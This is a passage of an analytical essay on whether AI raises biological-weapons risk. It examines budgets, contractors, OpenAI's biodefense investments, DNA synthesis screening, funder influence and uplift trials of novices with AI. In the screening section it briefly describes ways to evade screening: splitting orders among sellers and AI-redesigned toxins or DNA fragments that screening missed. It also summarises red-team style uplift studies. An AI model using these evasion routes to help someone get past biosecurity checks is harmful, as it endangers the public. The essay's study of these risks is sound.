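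The prediction about money has better support. NTI responded to Trump's speech by asking for a stronger support unit. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) points out that many delegations have few staff and suggests that nongovernmental organizations could explain the science to them. NTI is such an organization and depends on donors, some of them linked to OpenAI. The suggestion is still reasonable, because Guthrie found that several delegations in August usually had just one person available.

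Other behavior fits the money prediction poorly. Lentzos and The Trench's writer both declined to endorse AI verification on the terms Trump offered, although American support could have brought their field attention and funds. This is modest evidence against opportunism, since criticizing Trump probably carries little professional risk among arms-control specialists. Governments would have to pay for a stronger treaty and have been slow to do so. In August the United States opposed letting donors that are not member states, such as the European Union, contribute to a proposed cooperation fund, and the Netherlands said it was unlikely to pay its share without EU money.

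Defenders of these institutions can reply that a mandate focuses expertise and need not distort it. VERTIC's researchers have studied for years how a government might hide a weapons program, so they could be expected to recommend remedies for that problem rather than chatbot filters. On this view, it is a sensible division of labor for these institutions to propose remedies that match their existing work and leave amateurs to police forces, DNA sellers and AI companies.

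The reply defends an institution that says only what it can contribute, but it does not support the stronger claim that other dangers deserve less attention. Lentzos made that claim in 2017, warning that a focus on terrorists might leave the world less secure. Whether it holds depends on how much amateurs can now do with AI, and most of the evidence on this comes from AI companies and the evaluators they work with, not from the treaty's specialists.

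## Biodefense budgets, contractors and new companies

Biodefense contractors have a more direct interest in the debate than treaty specialists do, because governments buy more of their products when a threat seems larger. In the United States, however, it is not clear that contractors have used fear of AI to sell their products or that budgets have grown along with the warnings. The companies that present AI as the reason for their products are mostly new, and OpenAI has invested in two of them.

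### A market with one main buyer

Smallpox no longer exists in nature, so hardly anyone outside government has a reason to buy a smallpox drug. The US government therefore pays to develop and stockpile such products. NIH funds early research. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) then funds companies to complete development, and often buys the first doses through Project BioShield. The Strategic National Stockpile then stores the product and replaces doses as they expire. BARDA and the stockpile both belong to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the Department of Health and Human Services.

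Purchases depend on official judgments about threats. The Department of Homeland Security issues "material threat determinations" for agents including anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, plague and the Ebola and Marburg viruses. According to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), these determinations largely drive investment in Ebola and Marburg products. A warning that AI might help someone design a new pathogen is less likely to produce an order, because nobody yet sells a treatment for that pathogen. Some companies could still benefit, because about 65 percent of the spending the budget calls for would go to emerging diseases and to technologies that work against many threats.

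Doses expire, so established suppliers can expect repeat orders. The table shows ASPR's estimates of the stockpile spending needed for some of these suppliers' products in fiscal years 2025 to 2029.

| Product | Maker | Estimated stockpile spending |
|---|---|---|
| Cyfendus, an anthrax vaccine | Emergent BioSolutions | $150 million |
| Botulism antitoxin | Emergent BioSolutions | $277 million |
| Tpoxx, a smallpox drug | SIGA Technologies | $325 million |
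| Jynneos, a smallpox and mpox vaccine | Bavarian Nordic | $360 million |

These are estimates of need, and Congress may not provide the money. ASPR lowered its earlier estimates for Cyfendus, Jynneos and two Ebola treatments because they did not match past funding or what manufacturers were producing.

The agencies that buy these products have a stake too. They estimate, without weighing competing priorities, that they need $66.9 billion over the five years, about twice what they would receive if funding stayed at the level proposed for 2026. BARDA's figure alone rises from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* quotes Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objects that the budget sets out no cohesive plan. The executive summary doesn't mention AI, though citing a frightening new technology could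 help justify a request this large. The total is also $4 billion lower than in the previous edition.

### How established suppliers make their case

SIGA depends heavily on one product and one customer. In 2025 it delivered $79 million of Tpoxx to the US stockpile and $6 million to a foreign customer, according to *SIGA Reports Financial Results for Three and Twelve Months Ended December 31* (2026). Its revenue fell from $138.7 million in 2024 to $94.6 million in 2025. Edison Group's *SIGA Technologies*, research that SIGA pays for, forecasts that revenue will fall to $66 million in 2026, then rise to $215 million in 2027. Edison expects a new US contract. The need to replace expired courses of the drug doesn't depend on progress in AI, and Edison estimates that 363,000 courses will expire in 2027 and need replacing.

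In August 2026, SIGA Technologies (2026) told investors that it had filled the last order under its US contract and that negotiations for a new one were running late. Its chief executive, Diem Nguyen, blamed the delay on reorganization and changing priorities at the health department, vacant leadership posts, and the transfer of the contract from BARDA to the stockpile.

Nguyen told investors that smallpox was a real threat and that governments were paying more attention to biodefense because of the geopolitical environment, but did not cite AI as a reason to buy. A company with a smallpox drug to sell could easily argue that AI will help someone assemble the virus from made-to-order DNA. As Transformer notes, scientists assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, this way in 2017, using DNA that cost about $100,000.

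The industry's trade group makes a similar case. In May 2026 the Alliance for Biosecurity (2026), which represents drug companies and laboratories, asked Congress for about $4.4 billion for BARDA, Project BioShield, the stockpile and preparations for pandemic influenza. It argued that many of these products "lack a viable commercial market" and that companies need predictable funding to keep making them. Its announcement does not mention AI. It requested $1.4 billion for BARDA, the same amount as in its *FY 2026 Appropriations Requests* (2025), so that request did not change after a year of rapid progress in AI.

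Emergent has less need for a new biological threat because it also sells Narcan, a nasal spray that reverses opioid overdoses. Emergent BioSolutions (2025) reported revenue of $231.1 million for the third quarter of 2025 and highlighted growing sales of the spray. Emergent BioSolutions (2026) reported revenue of $156.1 million for the first quarter of 2026. These two quarters can't establish a trend because government orders arrive irregularly.

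Contractors may say more about AI to officials in private. They also have a commercial reason not to mention it publicly, since fear of novel agents can make existing products look outdated. ASPR already wants another smallpox drug in case the virus becomes resistant to existing ones such as Tpoxx, and worry about AI could move money from Tpoxx to the new drug.

Supporters outside the industry can also argue for larger stockpiles without mentioning AI. In *How Donald Trump Can Fix US Biodefense*, an article for The National Interest, Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien calls stockpile levels "dangerously low" and urges a larger budget to replenish them. His consulting firm, American Global Strategies, reposted the article on its website, so readers would need to know the firm's clients to judge his stake. The claim about low stocks is easier to check, because officials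 can compare what the stockpile holds with what they say it needs.

### More warnings and less money

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that also works on biodefense, held a workshop in March 2026 to take stock of the field. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the previous two years AI's effect on biology had gone from a "boutique issue" to "center stage," while the government had closed or shrunk several of its biosecurity institutions. Alarm about AI and biology therefore does not reliably bring money to these institutions.

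The Council on Strategic Risks, which had found that spending peaked in 2024, concluded that the administration's budget proposals did not match its rhetoric on biosecurity. Contractors stood to lose money under the president's 2026 request. According to ASPR's figures, it kept the health department's total for countermeasures at about $6.7 billion but cut the share for BARDA and the stockpile from $3.1 billion to $2.5 billion, while NIH was to receive more. For 2027 the president requested $3.3 billion for ASPR, $355 million less than in 2026, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights*.

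Even the proposed increase for NIH doesn't show that its leaders had become more worried about biological attack. Infection Control Today (2026) reports that NIH's leaders had written in Nature Medicine about no longer making biodefense and pandemic preparedness one of three main priorities. It also reports that the government's biosecurity advisory board, which had reviewed the bird flu papers, had filled only five of its 25 voting seats and hadn't met since November 2024.

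The White House also lost most of its specialists. Former officials told The Washington Post, in the story that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, that a biosecurity team of up to 30 people had shrunk after Trump returned to office, and that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from the research organization RAND. The former officials spoke anonymously and have reason to portray the loss of their own offices as dangerous, but the White House did not address questions about the staffing changes. It said its commitment to dealing with the risks was "clear and ongoing."

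The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* cautions against treating White House reorganization and a smaller staff as proof that the country is less prepared, and notes that Trump wrote about bioterrorism before he entered politics. It still asks the president to make biological threats a priority, which suggests that they are not one yet.

Concern about AI gained officials' attention in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI gave the White House and half a dozen agencies a series of briefings on biological risk. Funding may follow that attention. Buchanan and colleagues describe a "boom-and-bust cycle" in White House interest that has lasted nearly 30 years. The largest boom followed a real attack, the anthrax letters. The government then spent or allocated more than $36 billion on biodefense by 2007, according to the Federation of American Scientists'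 *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007*.

The recent cuts had other causes, such as the administration's wider reductions in public health and science, and they might have been deeper without the warnings about AI. So the figures can't show that the warnings had no effect on spending, or that specialists aren't hoping for money. The defense analyst Al Mauroni thinks many are. In *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*, he accuses the public health community of borrowing the military term "biodefense" for years "to get more funding," and adds, "It doesn't work." If he is right, their financial stake has influenced what they say but hasn't brought them more money.

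### A developer that also pays for defenses

Private investors have been more willing than Congress to fund defenses against AI-enabled threats. Valthos, which develops AI software to identify biological threats and update treatments for them, announced $30 million in funding in October 2025, some of it from OpenAI. A month later, Red Queen Bio raised $15 million in a round that OpenAI led. Red Queen Bio aims to develop countermeasures to threats that AI could make possible, so it has an interest in people taking those threats seriously. The combined $45 million is less than half of SIGA's 2025 revenue.

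OpenAI also supplies technology through Rosalind Biodefense, a program it launched in May 2026 and describes in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. It pays for selected developers to use GPT-Rosalind, its model for life science research, and gives some government and allied organizations access to it. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, is developing software that predicts what a DNA sequence would do, so that DNA sellers can catch dangerous orders even when the design is new. Other participants include Lawrence Livermore and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants to cut the time it takes to develop a new vaccine to 100 days.

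OpenAI explained its reasoning a month later in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). Its tests show that advanced models can help with biological work, and it expects these abilities to spread, so it wants trusted partners to build defenses "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm." The argument has some force even for people who distrust OpenAI. The company said in July that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, appeared to lack the protections that American companies use. If such models can soon do what GPT-Rosalind does, withholding GPT-Rosalind from vaccine researchers would do little to stop an attacker.

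The objection is that OpenAI is helping to create the danger and stands to gain from the response. In its plan, OpenAI asks governments to pay for testing facilities and modernize how they buy technology, which could make it easier for the company to sell to them. It also promises safeguards and access controls, but the plan doesn't discuss whether companies should develop models' biological abilities more slowly. OpenAI's own releases encourage its competitors to keep up, which weakens any argument that slowing down is pointless because similar models will spread anyway.

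OpenAI probably has more to gain from the freedom to release powerful models than from biodefense profits. More than 900 million people use its products each week, and a small market that depends on irregular government orders would add little to its revenue. Supporting biological defenses makes it easier for the company to defend releasing its models. It may also earn the company goodwill, because researchers who depend on free access to a model have a reason not to criticize its maker. The OpenAI Foundation's grants to biosecurity groups raise the same concern.

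Shankar Sundaram, who directs Livermore's bioresilience program and praises the collaboration in OpenAI's announcement, also contributed to *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report that advises the US government on biological threats, including those from AI. Nothing indicates that the collaboration influenced the report. The report devotes a section to "critical gaps" in managing the biological risks of general AI models and an appendix to liability for those risks, neither of which is an obvious choice for someone trying to please an AI company.

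There is also a good case for making AI developers pay for some of the defenses. If their products increase the risk, this is fairer than leaving the whole cost to taxpayers. But under a voluntary program, OpenAI chooses who receives help and can withdraw it. A levy on AI developers, distributed by an independent body, would raise funds without giving any company that power. OpenAI's plan does not propose a levy.

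### The campaign for DNA screening

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI signed a letter asking Congress to require synthesis screening, in which sellers of custom DNA and RNA check what is ordered and who is ordering it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, reports that dozens of life scientists and national security specialists also signed, as did the DNA sellers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organized the letter. The signers warn that AI may "meaningfully erode" the knowledge barrier that has kept attackers from obtaining biological weapons. They also ask Congress to make sellers keep order records to help investigators.

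Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a screening bill in February. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation called the idea "noncontroversial," but it would affect the people involved very differently.

| Group | What it would probably gain | What it would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Another obstacle for anyone who misuses their models | Almost nothing |
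| DNA sellers that already screen | Competitors that face the same costs | Some extra record-keeping |
| DNA sellers that don't screen | Little | Software, staff and lost orders |
| Makers of screening software | Customers who must buy | Little |
| Scientists who order DNA | Protection from an attack that could bring harsher rules | Delays and perhaps higher prices |

The executives' warning partly goes against their own interests, because admitting that AI could help attackers invites regulation of AI. But the measures they request, as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes them, would all apply to another industry. The executives' interests are therefore easier to see in the remedy they chose than in their description of the danger. The same is true of scientists who accept that AI is risky but oppose limits on their own tools.

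Twist and Ansa asked Congress to regulate their own industry. The request may have been generous, but regulation could also help them against competitors that save money by not screening. Large sellers could gain further because some compliance costs don't depend on sales. For example, if screening cost every company $500,000 a year, it would take 5 percent of revenue from a seller with $10 million in sales and 0.1 percent from one with $500 million.

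*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) supports screening but warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Hopkins, who works at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, recommends expanding the US industry that screens orders for sellers. Small sellers could then avoid building their own systems, and companies would no longer have to judge orders they want to fill. The policy would also enlarge an industry that stands to gain from more screening. Fourth Eon could be part of that industry, so OpenAI is supporting both the proposed law and a company that might benefit from it.

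There are still good arguments for the law. When screening is voluntary, an attacker can look for a seller that doesn't screen. A law could close that gap, which responsible companies can't do by themselves. Screening would also work whether the attacker learned biology from a chatbot or at a university, so people who doubt that AI adds much risk can support it too. Hopkins points out that a US law could also influence foreign sellers, because they would have to comply to keep their American customers.

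An attacker might evade screening by splitting an order among several companies so that no single seller sees enough to be suspicious. The records that the letter asks for could help investigators afterward, but they wouldn't stop the orders unless sellers or officials compared them in time. AI can also disguise dangerous sequences. Microsoft researchers used it to redesign toxins, producing thousands of versions that screening software missed, then helped to patch the gaps. In a test that Anthropic reported in early 2026, its models could design DNA fragments that evaded screening or fragments that could be assembled, but none could reliably design fragments that met both conditions. Newer models may do better, so a law would need to let regulators update the screening standards.

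Trump ordered officials to revise the Biden administration's screening policy by August 2025, but despite this broad support, they missed the deadline by more than a year. The revised policy covers only federally funded science, and the amateur attackers who most concerned the executives in their letter are unlikely to have federal grants. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should cover other buyers and already has the text to do so.

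### Should general defenses come first?

Some specialists think attention to AI distracts from more basic weaknesses. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Steph Batalis agreed, saying that fixing basic gaps in biosecurity and biodefense is "where we'd get the most bang for our buck." The gaps include weak public health agencies, slow detection of outbreaks and the lack of a general screening law.

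This view suits people who work on biosecurity because it directs money to their field, but it is less convenient for Batalis and Manheim than it seems. Batalis works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which would have more reason to emphasize the importance of AI. Manheim also called for AI developers to leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of their training data, and accepted that this would make the models less useful for some research. Someone who only wanted to shift attention from AI to biology would have little reason to propose such a severe limit on AI.

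The participants in the Livermore workshop also expected the threat from terrorists to remain low, because nearly all terrorist groups want dramatic attacks for which they can claim credit, and a disease outbreak may be hard to recognize as an attack. They thought AI could help with parts of the work but couldn't replace the many skills needed to produce, store, transport and release a biological agent. Some of them still suggested more research funding, and even a new think tank on biological weapons. Their proposals concerned hostile states and biosecurity in general, which shows that specialists can ask for money while playing down one of the threats that would justify it.

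The best argument for general defenses is that they help whatever the cause of an outbreak. CSIS's *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, from a working group at the Washington think tank, takes this approach, covering natural, accidental and deliberate dangers. Better disease surveillance would have helped against Covid-19 whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, and it would remain worthwhile if fears about AI turned out to be exaggerated.

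Whether to spend the next dollar on general defenses depends on how much of the total expected harm comes from AI. Suppose the same sum could buy either a general defense that reduces the expected harm from all outbreaks by 20 percent or an AI safeguard that prevents half of the harm from AI-assisted attacks. The general defense would be the better purchase unless AI-assisted attacks accounted for more than 40 percent of all expected harm. Even rare attacks could pass that threshold. If natural pandemics were ten times as frequent but an AI-assisted one killed ten times as many people, each would account for half of the harm, and the AI safeguard would be the better purchase.

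General defenses might also work less well against an engineered pathogen than a natural one, because someone could design it to evade existing vaccines. Respirators and cleaner indoor air would be more dependable because they don't rely on recognizing a particular virus, and OpenAI's plan supports both. AI safeguards have the advantage of speed. Anthropic rewrote its biology filter in weeks, whereas developing a new vaccine or rebuilding a public health agency usually takes years.

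Governments and AI companies can often support both AI safeguards and medical countermeasures, because the money comes from different places. Anthropic pays for its own filters, and removing them would not add doses to the national stockpile. The choice is harder for Congress and donors, who can fund either kind of work, and for the few specialists in both biology and AI, who must decide which to work on.

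## Funders and findings in studies of AI-assisted biological attacks

Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has had an unusual amount of influence over that decision. It has supported many of the groups that study whether AI could help someone carry out a biological attack. The foundation is concerned about global catastrophes, so if its money biased the research, one would expect alarming results. Some of the studies are alarming, but others with equally worried backers found no clear effect.

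### A large donor in a small field

In 2017 the foundation gave Johns Hopkins University $16 million, its largest biosecurity grant until then. Inside Philanthropy's *Bill Gates Sees a Threat That Could Kill 30 Million People* reports that it made the grant because few people were working on biological risks that could cause a global catastrophe and there was little independent policy research on biosecurity.

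Filippa Lentzos argued in 2019 that grants on this scale were pulling the field toward the wrong risks. Biosecurity covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and reckless research as well as deliberate attacks, and Lentzos considered global catastrophe an "extremely unlikely" part of it. Yet the grants were absorbing many of the field's experienced researchers, and Lentzos feared that the funding might permanently change how specialists think. In 2017, Lentzos had noted that interest in bioterrorism usually rises after an incident such as the anthrax letters, but was then rising because of Bill Gates's warnings.

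Open Philanthropy has kept spending, and lists grants of $6.5 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, which tracked the fall in US biosecurity spending; $5.1 million to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank; and $4.6 million to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models know about dangerous biology, received $8 million in three grants, half for detecting outbreaks and half for general support. Other grants paid for work on a flu drug and on disinfecting air with ultraviolet light, projects that would help against ordinary diseases as well as extreme risks.

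The foundation's supporters replied that a new donor can enlarge a field without taking anything from other work. They added that governments steer research too, and that politicians who face an election every few years have little reason to prepare for rare disasters. They also asked for an argument that catastrophes were unlikely enough to ignore.

One person who had asked biosecurity researchers about the foundation reported that they were glad of the money but uneasy about how suddenly it had changed which projects could get funding. They considered global catastrophes a valid concern, but not one that should crowd out other research. This account is secondhand, but it's better evidence for Lentzos's complaint than the defenses are against it, because the researchers had doubts about grants they could hope to benefit from. Lentzos also took a risk by criticizing such a generous donor,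 although the shift of money toward engineered pandemics drew funding away from Lentzos's own subject.

### The missing control groups

In 2023 a pseudonymous writer asked in an essay whether research on bioterrorism and open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, was propaganda or science. The writer looked up every citation about biological risk in a Centre for the Governance of AI paper that argued some future models would be too dangerous to release openly.

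The author looked for evidence that models provide information people couldn't easily get elsewhere, and that lacking this information is what stops attackers. If 99.9 percent of the difficulty lies in something else, such as obtaining materials, a model can remove only the remaining 0.1 percent.

According to the essay, none of the cited work provided good evidence of either. In the most frequently cited experiment, students without scientific training asked chatbots about pandemics and got alarming answers, but no comparable group tried to find the same information with a search engine. In a later paper by an overlapping team, people questioned a version of Meta's Llama 2 with its safeguards removed, again without a search-engine group. The best remaining evidence was a statement by Anthropic that models could speed up an attacker's work, but Anthropic had not published the tests behind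 it.

Much of this research came from organizations that Open Philanthropy had funded, including SecureBio, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several others in the chain of citations. The essay suggested that the foundation may have sincerely wanted an answer and received badly designed experiments, or may have wanted only research good enough for a footnote in a policy paper, and received that.

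In reply, a co-author of the Llama 2 paper agreed that a search-engine group would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had discussed adding one but decided against it. The co-author also accepted that the paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. Their main concern was future models, which they expected to work like cheap expert tutors. They asked skeptics whether they would bet that AI would have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years, and if not, why weapons would be different.

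The question is a good one, but a drug company, unlike a lone attacker, already has laboratories and trained staff. The concession matters more, because other organizations had cited the team's first experiment as evidence that AI made weapons more accessible. The policy paper did say in a footnote that it was not claiming existing models were already too risky.

Other defenders said that specialists withhold some evidence because publishing it would help attackers. The essay's author replied that an organization that wants laws based on secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in the reasoning it does show, and should pay critics to work with it. This standard is reasonable, although few organizations in any field meet it.

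The pattern of funding can't show which of the two explanations is right. Someone who had worked for a funded organization for a year and a half could recall only one project that the foundation had requested. But a foundation doesn't need to request projects if it mostly funds people who already share its worries, which would be a selection effect.

The foundation also funded skeptics. The essay cites a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the foundation had funded, arguing that turning a pathogen into a working weapon is a far greater obstacle than a lack of knowledge. Commenters quoted foundation-funded research arguing that AI would not ease testing how an agent spreads or the logistics of releasing it. It therefore seems unlikely that the foundation simply bought the conclusions it wanted. However, the essay's author found no mention of the Oxford paper on the websites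 where people who worry about AI discuss their research. Bias can therefore enter after publication, when people choose what to cite.

### Planning exercises and virology questions

Researchers soon began to add the missing comparison. In an exercise that RAND published in 2024, 36 people with varying expertise played attackers planning a biological attack. Some had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. Politico had reported in 2023 that RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, so the foundation's money evidently did not guarantee an alarming result. But the participants used public models that refused some of their questions, so the exercise may partly have measured how well the models'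 safeguards worked.

OpenAI avoided this problem in its own trial the same year by giving participants a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. Fifty experts with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat. The model raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Models have improved so much since then that both trials are now mainly of historical interest.

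SecureBio's 2025 Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems that come up in the laboratory. Each question has several statements, and test-takers must pick out all the correct ones. A random guess would be right one time in 16 with four statements and about one time in 1,000 with ten. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took the test, even on questions in their own specialties. The best models now score about 52 percent, compared with about 22 percent for experts, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

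Jasper Götting, who worked on the test at SecureBio, told Transformer that the team was shocked at first. Many specialists had assumed such knowledge comes only from experience. Götting came to think people need years of experience partly because they can't otherwise hold so many scattered facts in mind, a limit that doesn't apply to a model.

SecureBio benefits when its tests seem important to the foundation that supports it and the AI companies that pay it. The result also depends on SecureBio's rules, which gave the virologists 15 to 30 minutes per question and barred them from consulting colleagues, which they would normally do when an experiment fails. More fundamentally, the test can't measure uplift, because nobody used the models to do anything.

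*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift on this test and seven other sets of computer-based tasks. Most of the researchers came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers. Novices who could use several leading models from mid-2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI did better than the experts. The models alone often did better than novices using them.

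The effect is too large to be due to chance, but the participants were not typical beginners. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternately with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, did the longer computing tasks. Some people in both groups had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them. A malicious beginner might be less skilled at getting good answers from a model.

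### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from Active Site, a nonprofit that measures how much AI helps people do biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 156 hours over eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and leading AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

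Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI users did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. That difference was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was among participants who attended nearly every session.

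Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also got further through the tasks and did better on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, AI users came to think less of the models' help, while those without AI became more convinced that they were missing out.

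Three organizations funded the trial: the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies; Sentinel Bio, which funds work against catastrophic pandemics; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The first two each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board that authorized publication. Funders advised on the design but could not dictate it, and the researchers registered their main question before the participants started work. The researchers tested only whether AI helped participants, not whether it hindered them, which made a benefit easier to detect, but they found no significant benefit.

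A much smaller trial offers a rough check on whether the funders influenced the findings. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tried a basic genetic experiment with or without AI. It also found signs of a benefit that were not statistically significant. A significant result was unlikely with only ten participants, but the two trials had different backers and produced similar results.

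People on both sides could use the main result. Skeptics took it as confirmation that biology depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to learn from text. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing whether models refuse dangerous requests, acknowledges the gap between quiz scores and laboratory work, but adds that AI could still provide some uplift and that the high failure rate made the trial less informative. One of the trial's authors wrote in reflections published by METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

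SecureBio has since argued that the need for tacit knowledge is a smaller obstacle than it looks. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak distinguish expert judgment, which takes years to acquire, from basic laboratory skills, which they say people can learn in weeks. They point out that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that even high-school students enter competitions to engineer organisms.

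The trial gives this argument only partial support. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners, but about 94 percent of all participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. Students also have teachers. If the necessary skills are common, skeptics can again ask why so few of the people who have them have ever used them to kill.

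SecureBio and RAND also reexamined the trial's records. In one task, participants had to choose materials on a computer before assembling anything. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them succeeded in the laboratory, which suggested that the others lacked manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had tried an approach that could have worked. Of those 29, 41 percent succeeded, compared with 21 percent of the original 56.

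The models had often given bad advice, and the researchers report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. This explanation is convenient for SecureBio, whose virology test had suggested that models were already very capable, but the notebooks support it. The 41 percent figure may still be too optimistic for everyone else, since the people who chose correctly despite bad advice were probably more able than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that trials with newer models could show more uplift. Another trial can test this prediction, which makes it more useful than a general warning.

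### Trials that AI companies run

AI companies have a direct stake in the results of their own trials, though it can favor finding either more risk or less. Zhang and colleagues point out that Anthropic's early trials with novices had only about eight to ten participants. A larger trial in 2026, for Claude Mythos Preview, had 33 participants, and biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but none of the plans was fully viable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* rates Anthropic's expert trials as the most relevant to real risk, but notes that they follow no common standard, so their results are hard to compare with those of other companies.

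Meta's documentation for Llama 4 mentions a trial with novices but gives no results. Meta may have had an innocent reason for omitting them, but selective publication accounted for most of the funding effect that Oostrom found in drug trials.

The newest trial comes from Reflection, an American developer of open models. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which a small number of novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either a version of Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Outside specialists helped design the scoring. Fewer people in the Beam group than in the Kimi group produced a plan that earned any points, and the Beam group's best score was lower.

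This is the result a company about to release Beam would want. The comparison is still sensible, because a new model adds little danger if attackers can already use a more helpful one. But the trial didn't compare Beam with the internet alone, so it can't show whether either model helps novices. If every developer compared its new model only with the most helpful existing one, each new model could pass no matter how dangerous the existing one was.

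### What predicts the results

The table shows the main studies and the argument each side can draw from them. A study's funder is a poor predictor of its result, and the kind of task and the age of the models are better ones.

| Study | Who ran or funded it | Design | Result | Case for concern | Case for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND exercise, 2024 | RAND, an Open Philanthropy grantee | 36 people planned attacks with or without AI | No significant difference | Safeguards blocked some answers | AI added little to the internet |
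| OpenAI trial, 2024 | OpenAI | 100 people used GPT-4 or only the internet | Gains of 0.25 to 0.88 points out of 10, not significant | Experts gained more than students | Chance could explain the gains |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | SecureBio, an Open Philanthropy grantee | Models and virologists answered the same questions | By 2026, about 52% for the best models and 22% for experts | Models have practical knowledge | Answering is easier than doing |
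| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation | 153 novices in a laboratory | Success ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Too few finished, and newer models are better | High test scores did not carry over |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Scale AI and SecureBio | 57 novices on computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) | Beginners can get expert answers | No laboratory work |
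| Anthropic trial, 2026 | Anthropic | 33 participants, with experts writing plans | 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without | Experts gained significantly | No plan was fully viable |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026 | Reflection | Novices planned with Beam or Kimi K3 | Lower scores with Beam | No internet-only group | Beam adds little to what exists |

The most revealing comparison is between the trials by Hong and by Zhang, which both appeared in February 2026 and tested novices with models from mid-2025. The trial in which novices answered questions on a computer found a fourfold benefit, while the one in which they worked at a laboratory bench found no significant benefit. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different. But a funder that wanted a particular answer could probably have got it, without any dishonesty, by choosing which trial to pay for.

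### What a null result can show

The lack of a significant effect in the trial by Hong and colleagues does not prove that AI had no effect. They calculated that the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73 percent chance if AI had tripled them.

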